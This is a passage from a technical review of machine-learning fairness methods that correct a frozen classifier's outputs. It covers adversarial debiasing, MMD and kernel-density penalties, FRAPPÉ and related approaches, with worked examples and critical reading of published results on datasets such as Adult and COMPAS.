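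The bank example from the first section shows why adding the true outcome to the adversary's inputs works. Of the bank's 100 good payers, 60 belong to group B, and of its 100 defaulters, 60 belong to group A. An adversary given only whether someone repaid can therefore predict the group correctly 60% of the time. The predictor can't change that, so it produces no gradient. The predictor is penalized only if its output improves the adversary's predictions beyond that level, so a perfect model would not be penalized.

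Zhang and colleagues proved that, under strong conditions, this training makes the output independent of the group. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that has learned nothing does best by predicting 50% for everyone, which gives a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.693. The best possible adversary would get below that if the output depended on the group at all, so if it can't, the output is independent of the group. The proof that training reaches this point assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues concede that neural networks rarely meet these assumptions. A limited adversary also weakens the guarantee. For example, one that fits a straight line can rule out only a linear relationship between output and group.

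They tested the method on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, equalized odds as the goal and logistic regression as the predictor.

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |

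The remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance. However, the gap in false negatives narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men, rather than recognising more high-earning women. The p-rule, calculated from the published counts, rose only from 0.32 to 0.54, since equalized odds doesn't require equal rates of favourable decisions.

### Training with the classifier frozen

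Di Gennaro and colleagues train the correction, instead of the predictor, against the adversary. The frozen model's logit z is a fixed input, and training updates only the adversary and the network that computes the factor r.

1. Run the frozen model once over the training data and store each person's logit.
2. Draw a batch of people, compute r from their features and multiply it by z.
3. Feed the corrected logits to the adversary, compare its guesses with the recorded groups, and adjust its weights to lower its loss.
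4. Hold the adversary's weights still and compute the correction's loss, which subtracts the adversary's loss. Trace the gradient back through the adversary and the corrected logit to the weights of r. It goes no further, because z has no trainable weights behind it.
5. Move the correction's weights one small step, and return to step 2 with a new batch until the losses settle.
6. Discard the adversary. Repeat the whole procedure with other penalty weights, and choose among the results on data held back from training.

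The sensitive attribute appears only in steps 3 and 4 and in the final check. For equalized odds, the adversary in step 3 also receives the true outcome. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe this variant of RBMD but leave testing it to later work.

Multiplying by z also affects how much each person influences training. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the weights of r is the gradient at the corrected logit times z. A person with a frozen score of exactly 0.5 contributes nothing, and a person at 0.95 contributes about fifteen times as much as one at 0.55, other things being equal. In an additive correction, the multiplier is 1 for everybody. The weighting by z may be another reason RBMD and COMMOD do not concentrate their changes on borderline cases.

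The adversary can be a different type of model from the correction. Eberhard and colleagues used boosted trees for the classifier and the correction, but logistic regression for the adversary. Boosting is poorly suited to the adversary because it adds trees one at a time and never revises the earlier ones, while the adversary's input, the corrected output, changes throughout training.

### How a weak adversary can fail

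An example with six people shows that a logistic adversary also has a weakness. The frozen classifier gives the three people in group A logits of +1, +1 and −1, and the three in group B logits of +1, −1 and −1. The bank therefore accepts two people from A and one from B.

Suppose the features distinguish these people well enough for the correction to give each person their own factor, and it halves A's two positive logits and B's two negative ones. Group A now has +0.5, +0.5 and −1, and group B has +1, −0.5 and −0.5, so both means are zero. A logistic adversary computes the probability of group A as σ(*a* × logit + *b*), and when the means are equal its best slope *a* is zero. Its loss rises from 0.637 to 0.693, which is exactly chance level. But every factor was positive, so no decision changed and the p-rule is still 0.5.

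The ratio penalty makes this outcome more likely. Each of the four halvings adds 0.25 to the penalty, for a total of 1. Making the groups truly identical requires multiplying one of B's logits by −1, to turn it from −1 to +1, which adds 4.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary for Adult would have detected the disparity, because it multiplies the logit by a learned number, at least 1, before turning it back into a score. In the example, a multiplier of 1 gives average scores of 0.505 and 0.495, which are hard to tell apart. A multiplier of 10 moves nearly every score close to 0 or 1, and the averages become 0.66 and 0.34, close to the real acceptance rates. But it also makes the curve from logit to score almost flat away from the cut-off. At a logit of 1 or −1, the slope is several hundred times smaller than with a multiplier of 1, so the adversary detects the disparity but gives the correction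 little gradient for removing it.

A very flexible adversary can push the correction further than demographic parity requires. If group A had logits of +2, +2 and −1 and group B had +1, +1 and −1, the bank would accept two people from each, and demographic parity would hold. The adversary could still use the difference between +2 and +1 to predict the group, so training would keep changing the scores. This is useful if the bank may later move its cut-off, because scores that are independent of the group give parity at every cut-off. If the cut-off is fixed, the extra changes may reduce accuracy with no benefit.

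### How reliable is adversarial training?

Zhang and colleagues called the method "hard to get right and often touchy" because it diverged quickly with poor settings. On the Adult dataset, training at first got stuck in local minima, often nearer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They overcame this by raising α with the square root of the step number while shrinking the predictor's step size.

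This trouble persists in more recent experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained neural networks on Adult with several fairness penalties. With no penalty, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 16.5 percentage points. With an adversary, the gap averaged 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%. A simple penalty on the difference between the groups' mean scores cut the gap to 1.3 points at 82.4% accuracy.

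Liu and colleagues were promoting their own penalty, and they tried only ten weights for the adversary. Eberhard and colleagues searched for the weight and brought adversarial debiasing to a p-rule of about 1 on Adult, so the method can work there. The bad result mostly shows how much the settings matter. The ranges Di Gennaro and colleagues searched when tuning RBMD give the same impression, since λ_fair ran up to 3 on Law School but only up to 0.1 on COMPAS. Across the many datasets that Simson and colleagues assembled, adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably, and it often had a sharp tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

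Group information can also survive training that appears to have removed it. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary to remove information about other attributes of the samples. The adversary's predictions of those attributes got worse during training, as intended. But a new logistic regression, fitted afterwards to the network's internal representation, still recovered a considerable amount about them. Strengthening the adversarial term usually, but not always, reduced how much it could recover. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have too little capacity, or that the attribute may be correlated with the target, so that removing it would also harm the prediction.

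An adversary can fail even when it has enough capacity. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes an attempt to remove patients' recorded gender from vectors exported by a language model. The adversary was a two-layer network, yet a logistic regression fitted afterwards still identified gender well above chance. A two-layer network can represent anything that a logistic regression can, so the adversary probably failed to keep up with a representation that changed at every step. Fitting a new adversary from scratch after training is therefore a better check than relying on the old one's loss.

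These two experiments concern internal representations made up of many numbers, whereas a correction outputs only one. A representation may also contain information that doesn't affect decisions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), a probe of an image classifier's last hidden layer recovered the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.97 for a model trained on balanced data, although that model performed much better on its worst-off group. The direct test of a correction is to compare decisions across groups on new data, which would reveal the failure in the six-person example.

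### Penalties that can replace the adversary

A formula for the difference between the groups' outputs can replace the adversary in the loss. Its gradient then trains the correction directly, so no second model has to be updated alongside it. The six-person example shows how the candidate formulas differ. In every row except the adversary's loss, zero means no disparity by that measure.

| Measure | Frozen logits | After rescaling |
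|---|---|---|
| Actual gap in acceptance rates | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Logistic adversary's loss (chance is 0.693) | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Correlation between logit and group | 0.33 | 0 |
| Distribution distance (MMD, kernel length 1) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Kernel estimate of the acceptance gap (width 0.25) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.33 | 1 |

Ordinary correlation fails in the same way as the logistic adversary. In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness* (2019), Prost, Qian and colleagues at Google studied MinDiff, a family of penalties that match the outputs of two groups. On the Adult dataset, a correlation penalty could not bring the gap in false positive rates below 0.02, however heavily they weighted it. They suspected that the penalty matched only the mean and variance of the scores.

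Their alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole distributions. It defines the similarity of two outputs a distance d apart as exp(−d²/l²), where l is the kernel length. It adds the average similarity of pairs within group A to that within group B, and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs across the groups. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. On Adult, MMD brought the false positive gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%, compared with 84.5% with no penalty. In one of Google's production classifiers, the protected group's false positive rate was still 2.82 times the majority's under MMD, compared with 5.22 times under the correlation penalty.

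MMD suits a lender that uses the scores at several cut-offs and compares a few distinct groups. It can also work when only some of the training data has group labels, which is the setting Prost and colleagues assumed. To equalise one error rate, the user computes MMD only on people with the relevant true outcome. Prost and colleagues used negative cases to equalise false positive rates, and *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) gives the version for false negatives. MMD also works on a frozen model's outputs. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* used it to train a small group-blind network on the predictions of frozen language models.

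The kernel length must be chosen carefully. Prost and colleagues got the best results between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores, and accuracy dropped when the length was much smaller. Liu and colleagues' own penalty compares distributions with a similar kernel. In one test on Adult, short kernel lengths reduced the parity gap to 3 or 4 points, but accuracy fell to 25%, roughly what a model would get by predicting a high income for everybody. With longer lengths, accuracy recovered, but the gap was 13 to 22 points. Liu and colleagues concluded that the penalty was not hypersensitive to kernel length, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

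If the bank has one fixed cut-off and cares only about acceptance rates, it can penalise the gap in those rates. However, an acceptance rate doesn't change when a logit moves from −0.5 to −0.4, so it has no useful gradient. *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Cho, Hwang and Suh, 2020) uses a smooth estimate instead. Kernel density estimation replaces each output with a small bell curve centred on it, and the area above the cut-off estimates the acceptance rate. In the six-person example, this gives rates of 0.65 and 0.35, so the penalty stays high until decisions change. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, also released its reviews (NeurIPS, 2020). The meta-reviewer judged the results more stable than those of adversarial training, while a reviewer noted that the method handles only binary outcomes and may not scale to many dimensions. Neither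 limit matters much for a correction that outputs a single logit for a yes-or-no decision.

A continuous attribute such as age fits none of these group comparisons well. Splitting people at 40 would hide a disparity between people aged 20 and 39. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation does not require a split. It is the highest correlation that any function of the output can have with any function of the attribute. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it is zero if and only if the output and attribute are independent. If acceptance rose until age 40 and then fell, the ordinary correlation between age and acceptance could be zero, but the maximal correlation would not be.

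Maximal correlation is hard to estimate from a sample. In the six-person example it jumps to 1, because each corrected logit now occurs in only one group and a suitable function can match every logit to its group. The same would happen in any sample where no two people share a score, so a practical estimate has to restrict the functions. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) either estimate the functions with an adversarial network or reduce an upper bound on the correlation, also estimated with a neural network. The adversarial network brings back the instability that the other penalties avoid. Liu and colleagues found training with maximal correlation noisy and sensitive to settings, and it gave 80.1% accuracy on Adult with a parity gap of 3.8 points. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) gives an algorithm with a convergence guarantee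 for binary attributes, but MMD and kernel density estimates already work for those.

Each penalty enforces only the fairness criterion it measures. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on Adult, the penalty on mean scores nearly eliminated the parity gap but raised the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to 20.2 points, and the MMD penalty raised it to 17.5. A bank that wants to treat good payers equally should therefore compute the penalty among good payers from the start.

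## Can a correction learned afterwards match a model retrained for fairness?

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) showed in *FRAPPÉ* that a correction often achieves as good a compromise between accuracy and disparity as retraining, even though retraining can change every parameter of the classifier. They proved that the two approaches lead to the same model for linear and logistic regression, and in their experiments a correction also did as well as retraining when the model was a neural network.

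FRAPPÉ adds a learned amount t(x), computed from all of a person's features, to the frozen logit z(x). Training chooses the function t that minimises

(average distance between corrected and frozen scores) + λ × (fairness penalty).

In classification, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two scores agree and grows as they move apart. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the distance is the squared difference. The penalty can be any that researchers use in retraining, such as the MMD or kernel density penalties from the previous section, and λ sets its strength.

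The distance term needs only features and frozen scores, so it can use data from people with no recorded group or outcome. The penalty needs each person's group, and also their true outcome for error-rate criteria, but it can use a different and much smaller set of people. Once trained, the correction does not use a person's group as an input.

Unlike RBMD, FRAPPÉ has no term that compares corrected scores with true outcomes. Instead, it penalizes corrected scores that differ from the frozen model's. Retraining does compare each prediction with the true outcome, so it may seem odd that FRAPPÉ could compete with it.

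### Why staying close can be the same as staying accurate

Linear regression shows the reason most simply. The model predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of the features, θ·x, and the frozen weights θ₀ are the ones with the smallest total squared error. For any other weights θ,

Σ(y − θ·x)² = Σ(y − θ₀·x)² + Σ(θ₀·x − θ·x)² + 2Σ(y − θ₀·x)(θ₀·x − θ·x).

The first sum on the right is the frozen model's own error, which doesn't depend on θ. The last sum is zero. At the least-squares solution, the errors multiplied by any feature add up to zero, because otherwise changing that feature's weight would reduce the total error. The new and frozen predictions are both weighted sums of features, so their difference is too, and the errors multiplied by it also add up to zero. That leaves the middle sum, the squared distance between the new predictions and the frozen ones.

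In a small example, two people have feature values 1 and 2 and outcomes 3 and 1. The best slope is 1, which predicts 1 and 2 and has a total squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. If a fairness penalty lowers the slope to 0.5, the predictions become 0.5 and 1, and the error rises to 6.25 + 0 = 6.25. The squared distance between the new predictions and the frozen ones is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which equals the increase in error. The increase can therefore be calculated from the two sets of predictions, without the outcomes.

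Retraining for fairness minimises the total error plus λ times the penalty, while FRAPPÉ minimises the distance plus λ times the same penalty. The two objectives differ by a constant, so the same solution minimises both for every penalty and every λ. Varying λ therefore traces the same fairness-accuracy frontier with either method.

Ţifrea and colleagues proved this for generalised linear models, which apply a fixed formula to a weighted sum of features. Logistic regression is one of them. The proof requires an average loss that has the form F(θ) − θ·G, where F is strictly convex and only G, an average over the training data, depends on the outcomes. The distance is then the Bregman divergence of F, the gap between F and its tangent at the frozen weights:

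D(θ, θ₀) = F(θ) − F(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Since θ₀ minimises the loss, ∇F(θ₀) equals G. Substituting G turns the divergence into the original loss, F(θ) − θ·G, plus a constant. The frozen weights therefore contain all the information about outcomes that the loss uses. The divergence is the squared difference for linear regression and the KL divergence for logistic regression.

### Where the proof stops

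A neural network's weights multiply one another across layers, so its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs with one weight each. Its loss therefore doesn't have the required form, and the last sum in the expansion need not vanish. Training a network fully ensures only that its errors, multiplied by the output changes that a tiny adjustment of its weights would produce, sum to zero. A fairness correction can be a large change of a different kind, and it may repair some of the network's errors or add to them.

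Suppose a bank's network scores self-employed applicants too low, and most of these applicants belong to group A. Retraining for fairness could raise their scores and thereby improve accuracy. FRAPPÉ would penalize the same increase because it departs from the original network's frozen scores.

The theorem can also fail to hold for logistic regression. It assumes that the frozen weights are the best ones on the data used for the correction, and that the correction is also a weighted sum of the same features. These assumptions may not hold for a bought model, because the vendor may have trained it on data about other people, penalized large weights, or used features that the buyer doesn't have. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect that correcting a bought model can match retraining, but doesn't guarantee it.

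### How well FRAPPÉ kept up in experiments

Ţifrea and colleagues took four retraining methods and built a FRAPPÉ version of each. The correction in all of them was linear.

| Retraining method | Fairness criterion | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| MinDiff, with the MMD penalty | Equal false positive rates | Network with three layers of 128 units |
| Kernel density penalty | Demographic parity | Network with three layers of 128 units |
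| Reductions, which imposes a constraint instead of a penalty | Equalized odds | Logistic regression |
| Maximal correlation penalty | Equalized odds | Logistic regression |

They ran all but the last on Adult, COMPAS and two newer datasets of school exam results, HSLS (over 23,000 US students) and ENEM (from Brazil). They tested the maximal correlation penalty on Communities and Crime, where the model predicts a US community's rate of violent crime and the sensitive attribute is an ethnic group's share of the population. No earlier post-processing method could handle this attribute, because it is continuous. For each method they varied λ and averaged ten runs with different random seeds.

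FRAPPÉ and retraining had similar frontiers in every comparison. This is hardly surprising in the two comparisons that start from logistic regression, since the theorem predicts it or nearly does. The error bars on Communities and Crime were also wide, which Ţifrea and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising the maximal correlation penalty. The three-layer networks provide stronger evidence, because the theorem does not apply to them and the correction was far simpler than the model it corrected.

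Ţifrea and colleagues tested whether a linear model is enough for Adult and COMPAS by retraining linear models for fairness on both datasets. These did worse than three-layer networks or boosted trees with a linear correction, so the corrected models had evidently kept the benefit of the more complex base model.

On Adult, the correction FRAPPÉ learned was strongly correlated, among people of the same gender, with marital status and relationship, which help predict income. On COMPAS, it was correlated with the number of prior offences. A group threshold, by contrast, shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. FRAPPÉ can treat members of a group differently, which may explain why it did well against FairProjection, a strong post-processing method that transforms each group's scores separately and so needs to know the group.

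The frozen models in that comparison were random forests, which average many decision trees. MinDiff cannot retrain them because it relies on gradients. Ţifrea and colleagues measured disparity as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. At its best, FRAPPÉ reduced this disparity by 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS, 32% on HSLS and 50% on ENEM compared with FairProjection, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. Across the whole frontier between fairness and error, its results were "on par or better". The FairProjection results came from its inventors' public code repository, so poor tuning by a competitor did not put it at a disadvantage.

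### What the time saving consists of

On Adult, tracing a frontier took 85.4 minutes with MinDiff and 11.7 minutes with its FRAPPÉ version. For the kernel density penalty, the times were 113.4 and 14.8 minutes. Each time covers 80 sequential training runs (eight values of λ, ten seeds each) on a machine with 32 processors. FRAPPÉ's times include training the frozen model.

FRAPPÉ was seven to eight times faster, but mostly because it reuses the frozen model. One retraining run with MinDiff took about 64 seconds. If training the frozen model also took about 64 seconds, each correction took about 8. An owner who already has a model can then get a corrected version in about 8 seconds instead of 64. Without an existing model, an owner who already knows the right λ saves no time, because training a model and then correcting it takes about 72 seconds. The time saved grows with the number of settings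 the owner tries. Owners usually try many, because the right λ depends on the dataset and they may later switch to another criterion or sensitive attribute.

An hour of computing is also a small expense for a bank. The same proportional difference in computing time would matter far more for a model that takes weeks to train, but these timings were measured on a small dataset and a small network.

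### When few people have a recorded group

Organisations often know the group of only some of the people in their data, because users may not want to disclose it. Ţifrea and colleagues simulated this on the Adult dataset by keeping the group labels for everyone in the training data, then for 1%, then for 0.1%, which is a few dozen people. The fairness penalty could use only the people whose group was known. Retraining could still use everyone's features and outcomes to learn to predict income, and FRAPPÉ could still use everyone's features to stay close to the frozen model.

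When everyone's group was known, retraining with MinDiff and correcting outputs with FRAPPÉ performed alike. When the group was known for only 0.1% of people, retraining did no better than a trivial correction that keeps the frozen model's prediction with a fixed probability and otherwise assigns the favourable outcome. FRAPPÉ reached equally small gaps in false positive rates and kept its accuracy.

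Retraining led to overfitting. A large network can satisfy a penalty on a few dozen people by memorising them. In one experiment, the gap among the labelled people vanished during training while the gap among new people kept growing. Stopping training early prevents this, but the network then doesn't properly learn to predict income. FRAPPÉ starts the correction only after that learning is finished. It outperformed MinDiff even when only MinDiff used early stopping.

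This could be a large practical advantage, though the evidence comes from one dataset and one criterion. The correction in this test was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, much smaller than the model it corrected. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training in two stages from the effect of having less capacity to memorise. Ţifrea and colleagues could also see that FRAPPÉ had worked because they knew the group of everyone in the test data. A bank that knows the group of only a few dozen applicants could train the correction but could hardly tell whether it had worked.

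### Using the frozen scores as outcomes

The fairness adjuster of Eberhard and colleagues is almost the same method, derived differently. It also adds a learned amount to the frozen logit. It trains with cross-entropy, using the frozen score as a pseudo-label in place of each true outcome. An applicant with a frozen score of 0.45 counts as 45% a good payer and 55% a defaulter. Cross-entropy against the frozen scores equals the KL divergence from them plus a constant, so the objective is essentially FRAPPÉ's, with an adversary as the penalty.

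Eberhard and colleagues derived a bound on how much accuracy this can lose compared with retraining against the same adversary. Let p be a person's frozen score, y the outcome, g the amount that the adjuster adds to the logit, and a the amount by which retraining changed the same logit. Then, summing over the training data,

cross-entropy of adjusted model ≤ cross-entropy of retrained model + Σ(p − y)(g − a).

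An applicant who repaid has y = 1, so a frozen score of 0.4 gives p − y = −0.6. Suppose retraining raised the applicant's logit by 1 and the adjuster raised it by 0.5. The applicant then contributes (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 0.3 to the sum. So the adjuster can do worse than retraining when retraining moved people further towards their true outcomes than the adjuster did. The sum is small if the frozen model makes few errors, if both methods change the logits alike, or if the differences between their changes are unrelated to the frozen model's errors. Eberhard and colleagues found that the last condition held in their data.

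The bound assumes that both models end up with the same fairness penalty, are flexible enough to reproduce each other's outputs, and reach their global minimum. It applies to the training data, not to new people. It also depends on the quantity a, which is unknown without retraining, so the bound can help explain a match afterwards but can't be used to guarantee one in advance.

Eberhard and colleagues showed that the adjuster and the retrained model coincide in the linear regression case above, where every model is linear and fitted by least squares, provided that the fairness penalty is convex and no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Their bound also leads to the result for logistic regression, although they do not draw that conclusion. In logistic regression, the products of the errors p − y and any weighted sum of the features add up to zero, so the extra term is zero.

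### A match on three datasets, two of them doubtful

Eberhard and colleagues then compared the adjuster with adversarial retraining, using boosted trees and the same training settings for both. They ran five-fold cross-validation with each of 50 random seeds, for a total of 250 fits per method and dataset. They searched for the adversary weight that brought the disparate impact close to 1. Disparate impact here is the p-rule with the protected group's rate always in the numerator, so it can exceed 1.

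| | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, frozen model | 0.7055 | 0.8036 | 0.6629 |
| Accuracy, retrained | 0.6980 | 0.7802 | 0.6588 |
| Accuracy, adjusted | 0.6977 | 0.7795 | 0.6584 |
| Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | about 0.70 | about 0.76 | about 0.55 |
| Disparate impact, frozen model | 0.8215 | 0.0000 | 0.6999 |
| Disparate impact, retrained | 1.0027 | 1.0337 | 1.0004 |
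| Disparate impact, adjusted | 1.0040 | 1.0466 | 1.0098 |

The adjusted and retrained models differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point throughout the table, though the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The extra term in the bound, averaged over people, is also tiny, between −0.0009 and 0.0007.

The paper mistakenly says these models achieved equalized odds, "i.e. Disparate Impact = 1". A disparate impact of 1 is demographic parity, and a classifier can meet equalized odds without it. The bank in the first section did so while accepting 30% of group A and 40% of group B, a disparate impact of 0.75. The paper reports no error rates by group and lists equalized odds among the criteria that future work could add, so its results apply only to demographic parity.

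The frozen model's disparate impact of 0.0000 on Adult is also strange. If that figure is right, the model predicted a high income for no women across 250 fits, or for so few that the ratio rounds to zero. Zhang and colleagues' classifier for Adult, without an adversary, had a p-rule of 0.32. The frozen model's accuracy of 0.8036 is also low, since a plain logistic regression reaches 85%. Eberhard and colleagues prepared the data with AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM. If that left only a few coarse features, it would explain both numbers.

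If that is what happened, the two methods did match on Adult, but this is weak evidence about how they would compare on a strong classifier that uses all of Adult's features. The frozen model was only about four points better than predicting a low income for everyone, and both methods lost more than half of that lead. With so little information in the features, retraining could not have learned much that the adjuster missed.

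German Credit also provides no useful evidence, because both fair models did slightly worse than a rule that calls everybody a good risk, which is about 70% accurate and has a disparate impact of exactly 1. On COMPAS, both models stayed ten points more accurate than the trivial rule, lost less than half a point of accuracy, and brought the disparate impact from 0.70 to about 1. The solid evidence here is therefore limited to one criterion on one dataset, but it agrees with FRAPPÉ's broader results.

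### Advantages that nobody has measured yet

Ţifrea et al. and Eberhard et al. list many practical reasons, besides comparable accuracy, to prefer a correction, but their experiments test only some of these reasons.

| Claimed advantage over retraining | Support in these two papers |
|---|---|
| Faster when trying many settings | Measured on Adult |
| Works for models that gradient-based retraining can't handle | Measured with random forests |
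| Copes with few recorded groups | Measured on Adult, for one criterion |
| Needs no outcomes for the accuracy part of training | Measured, with the frozen model and the correction trained on the same data |
| Can use a different dataset from the frozen model's | Argued |
| Works for a vendor's proprietary model | Argued; the researchers trained the models themselves |
| Lets one organisation handle accuracy and another fairness | Argued |
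| Makes individual decisions easier to explain | Argued |
| Can correct a system of several models at its final output | Argued |

The lack of a test with a second dataset matters most. Eberhard and colleagues suggest that a lender could correct its model on data that include people's groups but not their outcomes. The frozen model may be systematically wrong about the people in those data. Its scores would then be poor pseudo-labels, and the equivalence theorems would not hold. The same problem arises with a vendor's model if the people in its training data differ from the buyer's applicants.

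When a decision has to be explained, an additive correction shows the person's original score and the amount added to it. But Eberhard and colleagues used boosted trees to compute that amount, and nobody tested whether people could make sense of it. The correction also needs a custom loss function, so their claim that the method removes the need for one holds only for the frozen model.

The last row of the table concerns compositional fairness. When candidates apply for several jobs, each employer's model may be fair by itself, yet members of one group may still be less likely to get at least one offer. Retraining all the models together would be a lot of work, but a correction could in principle treat the whole system as one frozen model. Ţifrea and colleagues leave this to future work.

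### Later tests, and rivals

Other researchers have since tested FRAPPÉ and got weaker results. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* keeps FRAPPÉ's objective but averages the frozen model's score with that of a simpler model. On Adult, neither method was consistently better. On COMPAS, with a three-layer network, FRAPPÉ averaged 60.2% accuracy (±4.5 points), while the average of two models reached 65.0% (±1.0) and had a smaller parity gap. FRAPPÉ's wide margin suggests that its training sometimes went wrong.

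The same experiments include Reductions, a retraining method. On Adult, with random forests, it reached 84.0% accuracy with a gap of only 1.2 percentage points between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. No setting of the averaging method matched Reductions on accuracy and both measures of disparity at once. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, again with random forests, some settings beat Reductions on all three measures. The comparison favours averaging because it compares many settings with a single Reductions model. Retraining therefore still has an advantage in some cases, at least over this kind of correction.

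Averaging has one clear advantage over adding in survival analysis, where a model predicts a person's chance of surviving, or staying in a job, past each point in time. That chance cannot rise over time. Averaging two survival curves gives another valid curve, but adding an arbitrary amount to one can make it rise or exceed 1.

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) tested FRAPPÉ on regression tasks under demographic parity, increasing λ until it should have removed all the disparity. They used a network of 64 units and the MMD penalty to correct a linear regression, and compared FRAPPÉ with FAUST, their own correction, which is also group-blind. In the table, a value of 1 matches the uncorrected model, and disparity is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's distribution.

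| | Adult (predicting age) | Law School (grades) | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, FRAPPÉ | 1.06 | 1.52 | 2.37 |
| Squared error, FAUST | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| Remaining disparity, FRAPPÉ | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Remaining disparity, FAUST | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On Law School, FRAPPÉ's error rose by half while two thirds of the disparity remained. Generali Lince and colleagues blame unstable optimisation under a heavy penalty. They did not retrain any model for fairness, so these figures don't show that retraining would have done better. The same penalty might well have made retraining just as unstable. Their version of FRAPPÉ may also have had too little training, since it took 0.27 seconds on Adult but 11.4 seconds on a much smaller synthetic dataset of 10,000 people.

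FAUST corrects predictions without gradient training. It estimates each person's likely group from their features, pairs people who look like members of one group with people who look like members of the other, and moves each pair's predictions toward each other. Suppose two paired people have predictions of 10 and 4, and their features point to their groups equally strongly, with a weight of 1 each. In one version, a λ of 1 moves the predictions to 8 and 6, and a very large λ moves both to 7. In another version, nothing changes until λ reaches 18, when both jump to 7. The gradual version makes all the pairs somewhat more equal, while the abrupt one makes the pairs that are easiest to merge fully equal and leaves the rest unchanged. FAUST then fits a random forest to the results so that it can make predictions for new people. The pairing makes it much slower than FRAPPÉ. It takes 92 seconds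 on Adult, and the time grows steeply with the number of people, reaching about 45 minutes for 50,000 unless they are split into batches.

FAUST's results suggest that the difficulty near full parity comes from how FRAPPÉ trains its correction, not from correcting a finished model. A lender who wants only a moderate reduction in disparity may never run into this difficulty.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) combine training with later correction. They say existing post-processing often loses a lot of accuracy, while retraining finds better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy but must be repeated for each one. They therefore train a model's internal representation of the features so that a later correction will work well on it, and they report trade-offs as good as those from retraining or better.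 The model's owner can then choose any of these trade-offs without further training. This suits someone who is about to build a model and expects to adjust its fairness later, but it doesn't help a lender who has bought a finished one.

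## What limits a correction of the outputs in theory?

Demographic parity reduces accuracy under any method, including retraining, when the groups differ in the share of their members who qualify. Suppose 30 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B qualify, and a perfect classifier accepts exactly those 80. To equalise the acceptance rates, the bank has to accept unqualified people in A, refuse qualified people in B, or do both. The groups differ by 20 acceptances, and each changed decision reduces that difference by one, so at least 20 of the 200 decisions must be wrong, an error rate of 10%. Equalized odds doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the perfect classifier already has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups.

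Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, give the general formula for outcomes that the features fully determine. If group a makes up a share w_a of the population and a share p_a of its members qualify, the lowest possible error rate under parity is the smallest value of

Σ w_a |p_a − q|

over all common acceptance rates q. With two equal groups, any q between 30% and 50% gives the same 10%. With unequal groups, the cheapest solution changes decisions only in the smaller one. If group A were a tenth of the population, the minimum would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

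Real outcomes are never fully predictable, so the accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on how the scores are spread as well as on how many people qualify. Suppose 60 people in each group of 100 would repay. In group A everybody has a 60% chance of repaying, while in group B the features identify the 60 good payers exactly. The most accurate classifier accepts all of A and 60 people in B. The way to reach parity with the least loss of accuracy is to refuse 40 people in A, which loses 0.2 expected correct decisions per person (0.6 − 0.4). That is 8 decisions in 200, or four percentage points of accuracy, although the groups repay equally often. Parity can also require no loss of accuracy when the groups repay at different rates, if the most accurate classifier happens to accept the same share of each.

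### What a correction with all the features can reproduce

In principle, a correction that takes all the features as input can reach any combination of accuracy and disparity that retraining can. Let f(x) be the frozen logit and h(x) the logit of any model retrained for fairness on the same inputs. Adding h(x) − f(x) to the frozen logit gives h(x), as does multiplying it by h(x)/f(x) wherever f(x) is not zero. Whether training finds such a correction depends on the correction's capacity, the training data and the objective.

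Additive and multiplicative corrections need different amounts of capacity. If f and h are both logistic regressions on the same features, their difference is a weighted sum of those features, so a linear additive correction is enough. Their ratio usually isn't a weighted sum of the features, so COMMOD's linear factor generally can't turn one logistic regression into another.

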